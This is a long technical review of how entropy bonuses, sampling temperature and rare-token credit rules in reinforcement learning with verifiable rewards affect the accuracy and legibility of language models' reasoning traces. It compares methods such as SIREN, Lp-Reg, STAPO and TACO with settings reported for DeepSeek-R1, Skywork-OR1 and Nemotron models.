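AEnt's restriction on tokens may also be much looser than SIREN's or TRE's. The definition keeps the top 1 − p of tokens, with p set to 0.33 for one of the models. If that is a share of the vocabulary, as the wording suggests, about 67,000 out of 100,000 tokens remain eligible, including most of the tail. Spreading 1% of the probability over the eligible tail would then add 0.167 nats of entropy, compared with 0.171 for the whole vocabulary. Preventing garbled tokens would therefore depend mostly on the adjustable coefficient.

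Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 45.0% with GRPO, 45.2% with a plain entropy bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. Shen's theoretical explanation is that the plain bonus adds so little because the error it can introduce grows with the size of the vocabulary, the length of the response and the rarity of good responses. In a simulated task with 100,000 possible actions, a plain bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when fewer than 5 were.

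### Training that minimizes entropy

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, did the opposite. They removed the reward and trained models only to lower the entropy of their own responses, for ten steps on a single problem. The problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Its listed answer is slightly wrong (12.8 miles per hour instead of 12.7), but this doesn't affect the training because the method never uses the answer.

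Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%, compared with 47.7% for a version trained by RLVR on one problem. Other models gained much less or got worse. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.0% to 33.1%, and a model already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 49.3% to 44.5%. Results varied up to twofold between random seeds, and Gao and colleagues say they report peak performance when comparing models, so the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is closer to a best case than a typical one.

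Minimizing entropy should make stray tokens rarer. In the idealized calculation where one step of an entropy bonus acts like raising the temperature, one step of minimization acts like lowering it, except that training changes the model's weights.

This would also explain how the trained models behaved at different temperatures. Raising the temperature partly undoes the sharpening, and their accuracy fell steadily as Gao and colleagues raised it in testing. Models trained by reinforcement learning, however, often did better at higher temperatures. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reward moves useful tokens from the tail to the middle of the ranking, where a higher temperature makes the sampler more likely to pick them. If so, reinforcement learning does promote some rare tokens, but the evidence is indirect, since it consists of the accuracy trend and the overall shape of the score distribution,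 with no record of which tokens moved.

After about ten steps of minimization, entropy kept falling but accuracy declined. Gao and colleagues call this overconfidence and say that it can cause "significant deviations in outputs", but they don't show an example. Their other comments on the text are equally general, such as a warning that outputs may become too narrow.

Minimizing entropy also makes the most likely token more likely, so if a model has learned to begin sentences with "FFFFFF", it could make this behavior permanent.

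### Evidence about the text itself

| Method | Tokens that the method favours | Measurements | Evidence about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus (Jiang and colleagues) | Any token in the vocabulary | Accuracy, entropy | Examples of meaningless output at a coefficient of 0.005 |
| SIREN | Likely tokens at high-entropy positions, until entropy reaches its target | Accuracy, entropy, diversity, perplexity | One complete response and a chart of the selected words |
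| TRE-K | The two most likely tokens at every position | Accuracy, a learned reward, probability of the top token | No sample traces |
| TRE-P | The tokens that hold 99% of the probability | Same as TRE-K | No sample traces |
| AEnt | A top-ranked share of the vocabulary | Accuracy, entropy, response length | A remark about repeated reasoning when the coefficient was constant |
| Entropy minimization | Tokens that are already likely | Accuracy, distribution of scores | General remarks, no sample traces |

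None of these studies shows that reasoning traces stay legible. The examples from the exploded model show that too large a bonus can make the text illegible, but a stable run with good accuracy could still produce garbled text, as the SPAR models did.

SIREN's responses had higher perplexity than those of the other trained models, meaning that the original model gave their tokens lower probability on average. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence of diversity, but it could also be a sign of defective responses. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, favouring high-perplexity responses during training led to more than twice as many defective responses as favouring low-perplexity ones. Someone would have to read SIREN's responses to tell which interpretation is right.

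Jiang and colleagues print only one complete SIREN response, and it is readable. It responds to a problem in which Alice chooses a set A of positive integers and Bob lists every set of positive integers whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A. Each element a is the largest member of 2^(a−1) sets, so writing 2,024 as a sum of distinct powers of two gives A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, whose elements add up to 55.

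The model instead undercounts by one set for each element and settles on {1, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which also happens to add up to 55. Its check finds 2,017 sets, and it writes that this is not 2,024, but it keeps the set and answers 55. An outcome reward would give this response full marks, but a reader can find the mistakes because the text is clear.

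## Training experiments that single out rare tokens

SIREN and TRE control which tokens gain from an entropy bonus, but the reward still applies to every token the model samples, including stray ones. Several teams have therefore changed how the reward applies to rare tokens. Words that begin a useful change of direction, such as "wait" and "however", are often rare too, so if training suppressed all rare tokens, the model might stop checking its work or trying a second method.

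A good rule has to distinguish "wait" from "DataURL" across millions of tokens in every training step, too many for anyone to read. The rules tested so far use only the probabilities the model already computes.

### Uncertain positions and unlikely tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, generated more than a million tokens of reasoning with Qwen3-8B at T = 1 and calculated the entropy at each position. About half of the positions had entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.672 nats. As in the model that Jiang and colleagues examined, the high-entropy tokens were often words that connect or redirect the reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions appeared at the positions with the lowest entropy.

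The team then trained models with DAPO but updated them only on the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each batch. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 70.7% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when trained on every token. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 64.4% and 61.4%, and for an 8-billion-parameter model they were nearly the same. The 8-billion-parameter model was much less accurate when trained only on the other four fifths. These models therefore seem to learn mostly from a minority of tokens.

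Entropy measures how uncertain the model is at a position, which is different from how unlikely the drawn token was. If a sentence could start with any of 20 equally likely words, the entropy is 3 nats, but each word has a probability of 5%, which is far from rare. In the toy case where one sensible token has 99.9%, the entropy is only 0.02 nats, but a stray token drawn there had a probability of 1 in 100 million. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) notes that the two measures tend to go together but are not equivalent. It also describes an apparent conflict between training only at uncertain positions, where unlikely tokens are common, and reducing the influence of unlikely tokens, as Yang, Luo and colleagues did. Both methods improved accuracy, so neither measure alone can identify the tokens that matter.

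If the model trains only at uncertain positions, it skips a stray token in the middle of a word or a calculation, so the reward can neither reinforce nor penalize that token. But most of the nonsense in the SPAR team's Big-Math run appeared at the starts of sentences, where entropy is usually high and the reward would still affect it.

Wang and colleagues also tested temperature separately at uncertain and confident positions, without further training. Raising it at the uncertain positions gave much better results than raising it at the confident ones, where it could make the model write nonsense, as in the toy case. They argue that a plain entropy bonus causes the same problem, since it also raises entropy at the confident positions that keep the text fluent.

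### Protecting "wait" without promoting "cost"

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that ordinary training removes useful rare words. The study tracked five words that often begin a new line of reasoning: "but", "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however". Under plain GRPO, the model stopped sampling these words when they were unlikely. It still wrote "wait", but mostly where the word already had a high probability, which suggests a habitual phrase more than an attempt at a different approach.

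The words were far more common in failed rollouts than in successful ones, so training often penalized them. A model probably writes "wait" more when it is struggling. If so, the word gets a negative advantage because it tends to appear in failed rollouts, just as useless tokens can be reinforced because they happen to appear in successful ones.

An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.002 made the model sample words unrelated to the mathematics, such as "cost", "fine" and "balanced", along with word fragments such as "ere". Some occurrences of "wait" came at positions with more than 10 nats of entropy, where the model was choosing almost at random from its vocabulary. Accuracy collapsed sooner than without the bonus. Even at its best point in training, the 32-billion-parameter model with the bonus averaged 23.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.6% for plain GRPO.

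Huang, Xu and colleagues noticed that among tokens with a probability below 10%, the exploratory words were on average more likely than the irrelevant ones throughout training. Their method, Low-probability Regularization or Lp-Reg, uses this difference. At each position, a min-p filter discards every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result serves as a target, and a KL penalty discourages the model from giving up on tokens that the target includes. The penalty applies to a sampled token only if three conditions hold:

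- The token's probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch (0.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model).
- The filter has kept the token.
- The rollout has a negative advantage.

Suppose "So" has a probability of 80%, "Then" 16% and "Wait" 2%, and the last 2% is spread over tokens with smaller probabilities. The filter's threshold is 1.6%, so the filter keeps "Wait", whose share of the target is 2.04%. If "Wait" appears in a failed rollout, the penalty applies.

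In the version that updates the model once per batch, Lp-Reg's penalty raises the score of "Wait" in proportion to the difference between 2.04% and 2%, or 0.0004. A failed rollout with an advantage of −0.38 lowers the same score by 0.37, about 900 times as much. The penalty could still matter over many steps, because it always pushes in the same direction while the reward's pushes partly cancel. The penalty also lowers the score of a discarded token with a probability of 0.5% by 0.005, about 12 times as much as it raises "Wait". Some of Lp-Reg's success may therefore come from making discarded tokens less likely, not just from protecting useful words.

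| Method, with one update per batch | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.56% | 57.43% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 23.32% | 50.40% |
| Updates on the most uncertain 20% of tokens | 50.73% | 57.51% |
| Lp-Reg | 52.54% | 60.17% |

Lp-Reg beat the next best method by 2.66 points on the 14-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO gained more than that, 6.3 points, on the same model just by making one update per batch instead of eight. Each score is the method's best during training. Huang, Xu and colleagues also continued one 32-billion-parameter Lp-Reg run for 3,000 steps without a collapse. They stopped other runs when accuracy fell by more than 10%, so there is no other run of that length to compare it with.

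In one test, the researchers removed the filter and excluded tokens below its threshold from the updates. Accuracy collapsed and entropy exploded. They conclude that the least probable tokens are mostly noise and that the method must not protect them. The collapse may also have happened because the updates no longer penalized those tokens when they appeared in failed rollouts.

The only printed evidence of how the text reads is one complete response from a model trained with Lp-Reg. It answers a question about a square that is repeatedly divided and shaded, and correctly finds that half of the square is shaded. Every sentence is readable, but the response contains "Wait" more than twenty times and keeps restarting the same argument. The filter discarded ordinary words in this response, including "We", "also" and "that", because the filter only compares each token's probability with that of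 the most likely token.

### Ignoring one token in ten thousand

Unlike Lp-Reg, which acts on failed rollouts, *STAPO* acts on successful ones. In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) define spurious tokens as those that contribute almost nothing to a correct answer but receive disproportionately large positive updates. They argue that these tokens, about 0.01% of the total, are a key cause of unstable training.

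The experiments started from JustRL, a simple recipe with clip-higher and no KL penalty, under which entropy kept rising. The first variant ignored every low-probability token in correct responses. Entropy collapsed, as the covariance formula predicts when training reinforces only the likely tokens.

STAPO therefore ignores a token only if it meets three conditions:

- It appears in a rollout with a positive advantage.
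- Its probability is below 0.2%.
- The entropy at its position is in the lowest 75% among the tokens that meet the first two conditions.

The last condition spares rare tokens at the most uncertain positions because, as Lou and colleagues also argue, these may be useful experiments. Liu, He and colleagues also justify it by the size of the updates. They derive the squared length of the update to the scores at one position as

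A² (1 − 2p + Σ_j p_j²)

where A is the advantage, p is the probability of the sampled token and the sum runs over the vocabulary (clipping aside). For a very rare token, this is about 2A² if the model was nearly certain of another token, and 1.05A² if it was choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Taking square roots, the update at the confident position is only about 1.4 times as large, so the first reason is the stronger one.

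The results support keeping the rare tokens at uncertain positions. Accuracy dropped markedly when the team ignored those tokens instead, and ignoring a random selection of rare tokens gave results in between. With responses sampled at T = 1 from the full vocabulary, STAPO outperformed the strongest alternative by 5.8, 3.3 and 6.3 percentage points for models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At T = 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, the gains shrank to 1.1 to 2.2 points. The abstract's figures of 11.49% and 3.73% are relative improvements, not percentage points.

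The 0.01% figure is the share of tokens that the rule selects, not the share found to be harmful. Most of the examples that Liu, He and colleagues print aren't garbled. In one, the model writes that a company's ferry lines must be "broken", although it had given "removed" a probability of 86%. In another, it correctly factorizes 6,901 as 67 × 103 and then adds a stray "−1". Others lack a space or have a wrong digit in the middle of a calculation. The most frequent spurious tokens overall were digits and mathematical symbols.

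A few examples are closer to Carrie's trace. One response contains the heading "sume the number of points in the polygon" and continues "Let n yea the number of sides". The model gave "be" a probability of 88% and the token that starts "yea" 0.0003%. The response still reached the right answer, so ordinary GRPO would have reinforced "yea" as strongly as it could.

### Reducing credit for surprising tokens

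Lou and colleagues looked for such tokens in successful rollouts before designing a remedy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO at T = 1 and a top-p of 1, with no KL penalty, and had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rollouts with a positive advantage. The errors persisted over the first 50 updates, with the marked passages in the analysed rollouts containing between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint.

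This shows what they call positive-credit contamination in an ordinary run, but it doesn't measure garble. The errors include wrong calculations and irrelevant detours, and every token in a marked passage counts, even if most are normal. The language model that judged the text may have missed errors or marked acceptable passages. The figures are also totals, not rates, so they can't be compared directly with the early drop in defects that Deng and colleagues found at a top-p of 0.95.

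A more telling example is a rewarded trace from Qwen3-4B-Base on a problem about a distance in an isosceles right triangle. The trace begins an unnecessary table, breaks off in the middle of a formula and continues with "GE F C In", some Korean that includes the words for "don't pester", and "Daisy". It then says "You're absolutely right", restates the problem cleanly and gives the correct answer, 100. Its advantage was 2.6458, the value for one correct rollout among eight, and the Korean tokens received the full amount. Two other printed traces contain fragments of search or help text and broken pieces of templates. All of this text appeared without anyone raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus.

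Their method, Tail-Aware Credit Calibration or TACO, reduces the positive advantage of tokens that are surprising for their position. The tail-risk score of a sampled token with probability p is the average, over the model's own distribution, of log(α p_v / p), where p_v is the probability of each possible token v. This simplifies to

r = log α − H − log p

where H is the entropy at the position and α is 0.01. The score is positive when p is below α e^(−H). For 20 equally likely options, e^(−H) is 5%, the probability of each, so TACO flags a token if it is less than a hundredth as likely as a typical choice. The token then keeps this fraction of its positive advantage:

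w = 1 − λ (1 − e^(−r))

With λ at 0.9, the fraction of its advantage that a token keeps falls from 1 at the threshold towards 0.1 for the rarest tokens. In the toy case, where the model is nearly certain of another token, a token with a probability of 0.2% keeps about 28% of its advantage. It keeps its full advantage when the model is choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, because the threshold is then only 0.05%.

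TACO reduces the upward push on a stray token with a probability of 1 in 100 million from 2.65 to 0.265, which is still about a hundred times the push on a sensible token in the same rollout. The larger effect comes from leaving negative advantages unchanged. In a group with one success among eight rollouts, the average advantage of a harmless stray token falls from zero to about −0.30, so training tends to remove such tokens instead of letting their probabilities drift.

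The same penalty applies to useful rare words. If half of all rollouts succeed and a token keeps 10% of its positive advantage, its probability rises on average only if more than 91% of the rollouts containing it succeed. Under STAPO, successful rollouts can't directly reinforce a masked token. Lou and colleagues preferred a partial reduction so that rare but useful patterns could still build up, and their comparisons support that choice.

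| Model | GRPO | Advantage Reweighting | STAPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.63% | 29.62% | 29.30% | 31.83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.55% | 41.65% | 41.61% | 43.79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.09% | 44.30% | 44.90% | 46.30% |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 43.96% | not tested | not tested | 46.59% |

TACO gained 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO, averaged over eight mathematics and science benchmarks and three runs. But the rival methods may not have been run at their best settings. Lou and colleagues set Advantage Reweighting so that the rarest tokens kept 90% of their advantage, and they report a selection ratio of 20% for STAPO, whose own paper used 75%.

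They also tested variants of TACO on the smallest model. In this comparison, the full method scored 31.7%, against 29.8% when the rule used only a token's probability and 28.5% when it used only entropy. Removing all positive credit from the flagged tokens gave 29.1%. Reducing credit for randomly chosen tokens gave 27.0%, below ordinary GRPO, so the benefit depends on which tokens lose credit. In runs twice the usual length, GRPO's accuracy on competition problems levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept improving.

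*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) qualifies the idea of contamination. It reports that training raised the probability of about the same proportion of tokens in successful rollouts as in failed ones. It proposes that tokens appearing in both kinds of rollout receive opposing updates that cancel, while tokens specific to successful rollouts keep their reinforcement. Rewarding a rollout therefore doesn't reinforce every token in it. But cancellation within a group helps least with random garble, because a fragment drawn from 100,000 unlikely tokens will usually appear in only one of the group's eight rollouts, whereas a word like "triangle" will appear in all of them.

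### Where the rules misjudge a token

The first word of a response is a clear exception to the assumption behind all three rules, which is that a token is probably noise if its probability is far below that of the alternatives. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the most likely opening was between a thousand and ten million times as likely as the 20th most likely. Yet responses that began with the unlikely openings were correct nearly as often. In one example, the 20th choice was "Initially", and the response continued naturally to the right answer.

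The next table applies the three rules to tokens with invented probabilities. For "Initially", it assumes an entropy of 1 nat.

| Token | Lp-Reg | STAPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fragment at 0.000001%, where another token has 99.9% | Not protected | No positive credit | 10% of positive credit |
| "Initially" at 0.05%, where the top choice has 60% | Not protected | No positive credit, unless entropy is unusually high | 22% of positive credit |
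| "Wait" at 2%, where the top choice has 80% | Protected in failed rollouts | Full credit | Full credit |
| Nonsense word that training has raised to 2%, where the top choice has 80% | Protected in failed rollouts | Full credit | Full credit |

The rules treat "Wait" and the nonsense word identically because both have the same probability. They can slow a garbled token's rise from the extreme tail, but they no longer limit it once it has become a plausible choice. Lp-Reg could even keep failed rollouts from removing it. These methods would probably not stop the SPAR team's Big-Math model from beginning sentences with "FFFFFF" if they were applied after it had learned to do so.

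Long stretches of garble could also escape STAPO and TACO, because both are more lenient where entropy is high, and Jiang and colleagues suggested that strange text makes a model less certain how to continue. At an entropy of 5 nats, TACO gives full credit to any token more likely than about 1 in 15,000. But garble doesn't always escape, since TACO did reduce the credit for the Korean and the fragments around it in the printed trace.

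In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) examined a version that trains only on the 10% to 20% of tokens with the highest rewards. Some of these had a probability of at most 1% under both models. Replacing them with other high-reward tokens raised accuracy by 6.4 to 12.8 percentage points, more than replacing random ones did. This rule would keep a word that is unlikely under the student but likely under the teacher, while a rule based on the student alone might remove it. But this experiment also measured accuracy, and the rule would keep garbled tokens that the teacher had learned to write.

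### Whether the nonsense survives training

These experiments show that nonsense occurs in rewarded rollouts at ordinary temperatures. They don't establish whether it makes the finished models' reasoning harder to read, because no team graded the legibility of finished traces or compared it between methods.

STAPO's two test settings come closest. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 and setting top-p to 0.9 removes most unlikely tokens from the output, so a model that improves a lot under those settings was probably losing accuracy to its own tail. These are the average scores for the 14-billion-parameter model:

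| Training method | T = 1, top-p 1 | T = 0.7, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| Updates on the most uncertain 20% of tokens | 60.8% | 64.5% |
| JustRL | 55.7% | 66.7% |
| STAPO | 67.8% | 67.8% |

The model trained with JustRL lost 11 points when it sampled from its full distribution, while the one trained with STAPO lost none. Ignoring a tiny share of rewarded tokens therefore seems to have left a cleaner distribution. But GRPO's model also lost none, and its entropy had collapsed, so the gap may reflect overall entropy more than spurious tokens. The unlikely tokens could also have lowered the score through wrong digits or repetition rather than garbled text. Liu, He and colleagues attribute repetitive text to JustRL's high entropy, and they don't report how much of the output was garbled.

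Surprising tokens seem to have become rarer during TACO's training. In its logs, the average fraction of credit that tokens in successful rollouts kept rose from 0.996 to 0.9998, so the share that TACO withheld fell about twentyfold. Ordinary sharpening might have had a similar effect, and the logs don't include the same measurement for plain GRPO.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, gives a reason to doubt that ordinary RLVR often makes rare tokens common. The team took text written by trained models and compared the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to the next token at each position. The two distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for another trained with a more conservative method. Where they differed, training had mostly moved probability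 among tokens that were already candidates. In a smaller model, raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 spread the changes over more positions.

This comparison would miss a stray token whose probability rose from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, because such a change hardly alters the distribution. But it should detect a habit like the Big-Math model's, because frequent nonsense requires a large shift at many positions.

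## Temperature and entropy settings in published training reports

Developers who train reasoning models for release also choose temperature and entropy settings, usually for longer runs than those in academic experiments. Some publish them and occasionally comment on the text their models wrote.

*DeepSeek-R1* covers the largest of the models below. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Skywork-OR1, a set of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Skywork AI. Two reports come from the chip maker NVIDIA. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics and programming, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that went through five stages of reinforcement learning. A dash means the developer's main description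 of the run doesn't list the setting.

| Run | Temperature | Truncation | Entropy bonus | KL weight | Clipping range | Remark on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1 | — | None | 0.001 | — | Poor readability, mixed languages |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | 1 | — | None | 0.001 | 10 | Needed a reward against language mixing |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 0.7 | — | None | Probably 0.001 | Probably 10 | Incoherent at higher temperatures |
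| Skywork-OR1 | 1 | — | Adjusted to keep entropy at 0.2 or more | None | 0.2 | Bonus may raise "unintended tokens" |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 | 0.6, 0.85 and 1 compared | — | None | None | No effect | Reasoning became more compact early on |
| Nemotron-Cascade, human feedback and instructions | 0.6 | Top-p 0.95, plus top-k 20 for instructions | None | None | No effect | Less repetition and verbosity |
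| Nemotron-Cascade, mathematics and programming contests | 1 | Top-p 0.95 | None | None | No effect | Needed a penalty for language mixing |
| Nemotron-Cascade, software repair | 1 | — | None | None | No effect | — |

Clipping has no effect in the NVIDIA runs because they make only one update per batch of rollouts. Top-k 20 keeps only the 20 most likely tokens.

The truncation column has the most missing entries, although truncation can matter more than temperature. Two runs at T = 1 can expose the model to very different amounts of noise if only one uses top-p.

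A training report is good evidence that a combination of settings produced a model with certain benchmark scores, but weaker evidence about why. Developers usually run each setting once, so a difference may come from chance, and they have little reason to publish runs that failed. Developers who call outputs "incoherent" have seen them, but such a remark includes no count of incoherent outputs and no comparison with another setting.

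These developers' experiences aren't independent either. The Skywork and NVIDIA models all learned to imitate text from a version of DeepSeek-R1 before their own reinforcement learning. If their traces are readable, that earlier training may be part of the reason. All four reports also date from 2025, so they can't show how developers trained the strongest models of 2026.

### Why DeepSeek lowered the temperature

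DeepSeek trained R1 in two stages of reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate example responses) before each. It sampled at a temperature of 1 in the first stage and lowered this to 0.7 in the second because, according to DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, higher temperatures at that stage led to "incoherent generation".

The effect is in the direction expected from the arithmetic. In the toy case, a response of 32,768 tokens, the limit in R1's first stage, would contain on average about 33 stray tokens at T = 1 and 1.3 at T = 0.85, the temperature that worked best for AceReason-Nemotron. At T = 0.7 it would contain 0.012, or about one stray token in every 80 responses.

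It is less clear why T = 1 was acceptable in the first stage but not in the second. The first stage may have sharpened the model's scores enough for T = 1 to work, and the later fine-tuning may have undone this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* similarly found that a model trained by RLVR degraded less at high temperatures than the model it was trained from. But R1's first stage also came after fine-tuning, on a few thousand examples, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference.

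The data also changed, since the second round of fine-tuning included writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, which have many more reasonable continuations. A model that has learned this variety may be less certain at each step, and flattening its output distribution would then do more damage. The second stage also mixed several kinds of reward, though general instruction data and preference rewards entered only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. DeepSeek doesn't say when the incoherence appeared, so although the change of temperature is good evidence that there was a problem, it is only weak evidence of what caused it.

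### Three comparisons of training temperature

He and colleagues trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics at T = 0.6 and at T = 1, then tested both models at T = 0.6. The model trained at T = 1 learned faster and improved more. They report that when a model is trained at T = 0.6, its entropy either starts very low, as it did with mathematics problems, or falls to nearly zero within about 100 steps, as it did with programming problems, and learning then stagnates.

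One proposed explanation for the loss of entropy at low temperature is that the rollouts in a group become too similar. Even when some rollouts are right and others wrong, the update concentrates on the few tokens that differ, and those tokens soon take nearly all the probability.

The plotted comparison doesn't show this collapse, because the team's entropy control held both runs near 0.2. Part of the low reading may also come from how entropy is measured. If Skywork's code divides the scores by the temperature before computing entropy, as verl's does, sampling at 0.6 lowers the reading without any change in the model.

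Liu, Yang and colleagues make this dependence explicit by reporting "temperature-adjusted entropy", which is the entropy of the distribution that the sampler actually uses. They compared three temperatures during a stage of training on mathematics:

| Training temperature | Entropy at start and end | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | — | 62.0% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 43.8% |
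| 0.6 | 0.15, then always below 0.2 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 50.1% | 45.6% |
| 0.85 | 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% | 47.1% |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 51.6% | 45.7% |

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The middle temperature did best on all four tests, but its lead over T = 1 on AIME 2025 was only 0.1 points. Its 2.3-point lead on AIME 2024 is less likely to be due to chance in the testing. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of one such score at 0.7 points, so the standard deviation of the difference between two scores is about 1 point. That figure includes random variation in the test responses but not variation between training runs.

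They derive a rule of thumb from several trials that developers should choose the temperature at which adjusted entropy stays around 0.3. The table supports the rule only loosely. Adjusted entropy rose past 0.3 in the run at T = 0.85 and fell past it in the run at T = 1. The midpoints of the two ranges are almost the same (0.32 and 0.31), so the direction of change distinguishes the runs better than the average does.

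The higher training temperature produced the more certain model, which bears on the question of garbling. The model trained at T = 1 ended with an entropy of 0.22 at that temperature. The model trained at T = 0.85 ended with an entropy of 0.38 at 0.85, and its entropy would be higher still at T = 1, because a higher temperature flattens the distribution more.

This result fits the theory that a model compensates for noisy sampling by sharpening its scores. Liu, Yang and colleagues offer a similar conjecture. Early rewards were 3 to 4% lower at T = 1 than at T = 0.85, and they think this pushed the model towards safer choices and a sharper distribution. The result is the clearest sign of sharpening in these reports, but it comes from one run at each temperature, and they did not grade the text.

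Before reinforcement learning, raising the same model's test temperature from 0.6 to 1 lowered its score by 0.8 points on AIME 2024, 3.0 on AIME 2025, and at most 0.3 on the programming tests. The harm was mild, which suggests that the best training temperature depends on how much random sampling lowers the starting model's scores.

*Nemotron-Cascade* compares temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for training an 8-billion-parameter model on programming. Lower temperatures kept entropy steadier, but a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy. The developers chose 1 for the released models despite the risk of instability and entropy explosion.

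The training objective contains no entropy bonus, so none contributed to that risk. The top-p of 0.95 used in this stage should also have kept most of the extremely unlikely tokens out of the rollouts. But top-p is less effective at this when a model is uncertain, because the sampler must then include many more tokens to reach 95% of the probability.

The training temperature for these models went up and down between stages. The instruction-following stage, at T = 0.6, lowered entropy and shortened the reasoning. The developers report that training on mathematics and programming at high temperature then brought entropy back to a normal level. If they computed entropy after dividing the scores by the temperature, some of this recovery came from raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.

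### Skywork's floor under entropy

Skywork's developers first tried a fixed entropy bonus and found no reliable value for its coefficient. In one early experiment, 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. In later runs, which started from a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, every coefficient from 0.0005 to 0.01 eventually made entropy rise sharply and ruined the model, and larger values did so sooner. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero.

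The data mattered just as much. With the coefficient at 0.001 and all other settings the same, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. It is therefore hard to predict from one published run whether a coefficient will be safe in the next, even within the same laboratory and subject.

He and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with one that responds to entropy. At each step k they measure the entropy e_k and keep a running value c_k, which starts at zero:

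bonus coefficient = c_k if e_k ≤ 0.2, otherwise 0

c_{k+1} = c_k + 0.005 if e_k < 0.2, or c_k − 0.005 if e_k > 0.2

With invented entropy readings, the rule works like this:

| Step | Entropy | Running value c | Coefficient applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A single increment of c is ten times the smallest fixed coefficient that made entropy explode. This can work because the bonus switches off as soon as entropy passes 0.2, whereas a fixed bonus keeps raising entropy. As written, the rule would also let c fall far below zero while entropy was high, so the bonus would penalize entropy once it dropped back below 0.2 and needed to rise. The training objective requires a coefficient of at least zero, so the code presumably stops c from going negative.

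The entropy control used to train Skywork-OR1-Math-7B is meant to keep entropy from falling below 0.2 and has no effect above that level. SIREN's target, by contrast, corrects entropy that is either too high or too low. During Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's training, entropy generally stayed at or above 0.2 while accuracy on competition problems rose steadily.

The entropy control worked less well with four updates per batch of rollouts. It still prevented collapse and improved test scores, but entropy became unstable. He and colleagues speculate that the bonus, which covers the whole vocabulary, "may increase the probability of many unintended tokens". Theory and the experiments of Jiang and colleagues support this explanation, but it remains a guess because He and colleagues did not inspect the tokens. They advise against using the control with that many updates.

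Another of Skywork's choices makes any entropy bonus safer. An entropy bonus still applies when all the rollouts for a problem earn the same reward, which makes every advantage zero. Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, Skywork sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem. All 16 were right for 32.4% of the problems and all 16 were wrong for 21.4%.

Skywork removes groups that carry no reward signal from every batch. If these groups stayed and all responses were equally long, only 46.2% of the tokens would carry a reward signal, but all of them would carry the entropy bonus. The bonus would then weigh about 2.2 times as much, relative to the reward, as its coefficient implies. Removing the groups also prevents the bonus from becoming the only training signal left in a model whose entropy has exploded.

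### Fewer limits on drift

Skywork and NVIDIA dropped the KL penalty. Skywork tested this choice on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had already trained for one stage with a KL weight of 0.001. When Skywork kept that weight in the second stage, the model moved rapidly back towards the reference model, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 largely stopped improving.

The effect is strong even though the penalty's weight is small enough that it barely restrains any single garbled token. The penalty acts on every token in every batch, while many effects of the reward cancel out, so even a small weight can hold back the whole model, including its low-probability tokens. Dropping the penalty lets the model improve further, but it also lets the probabilities of garbled tokens drift when those tokens don't affect the answer.

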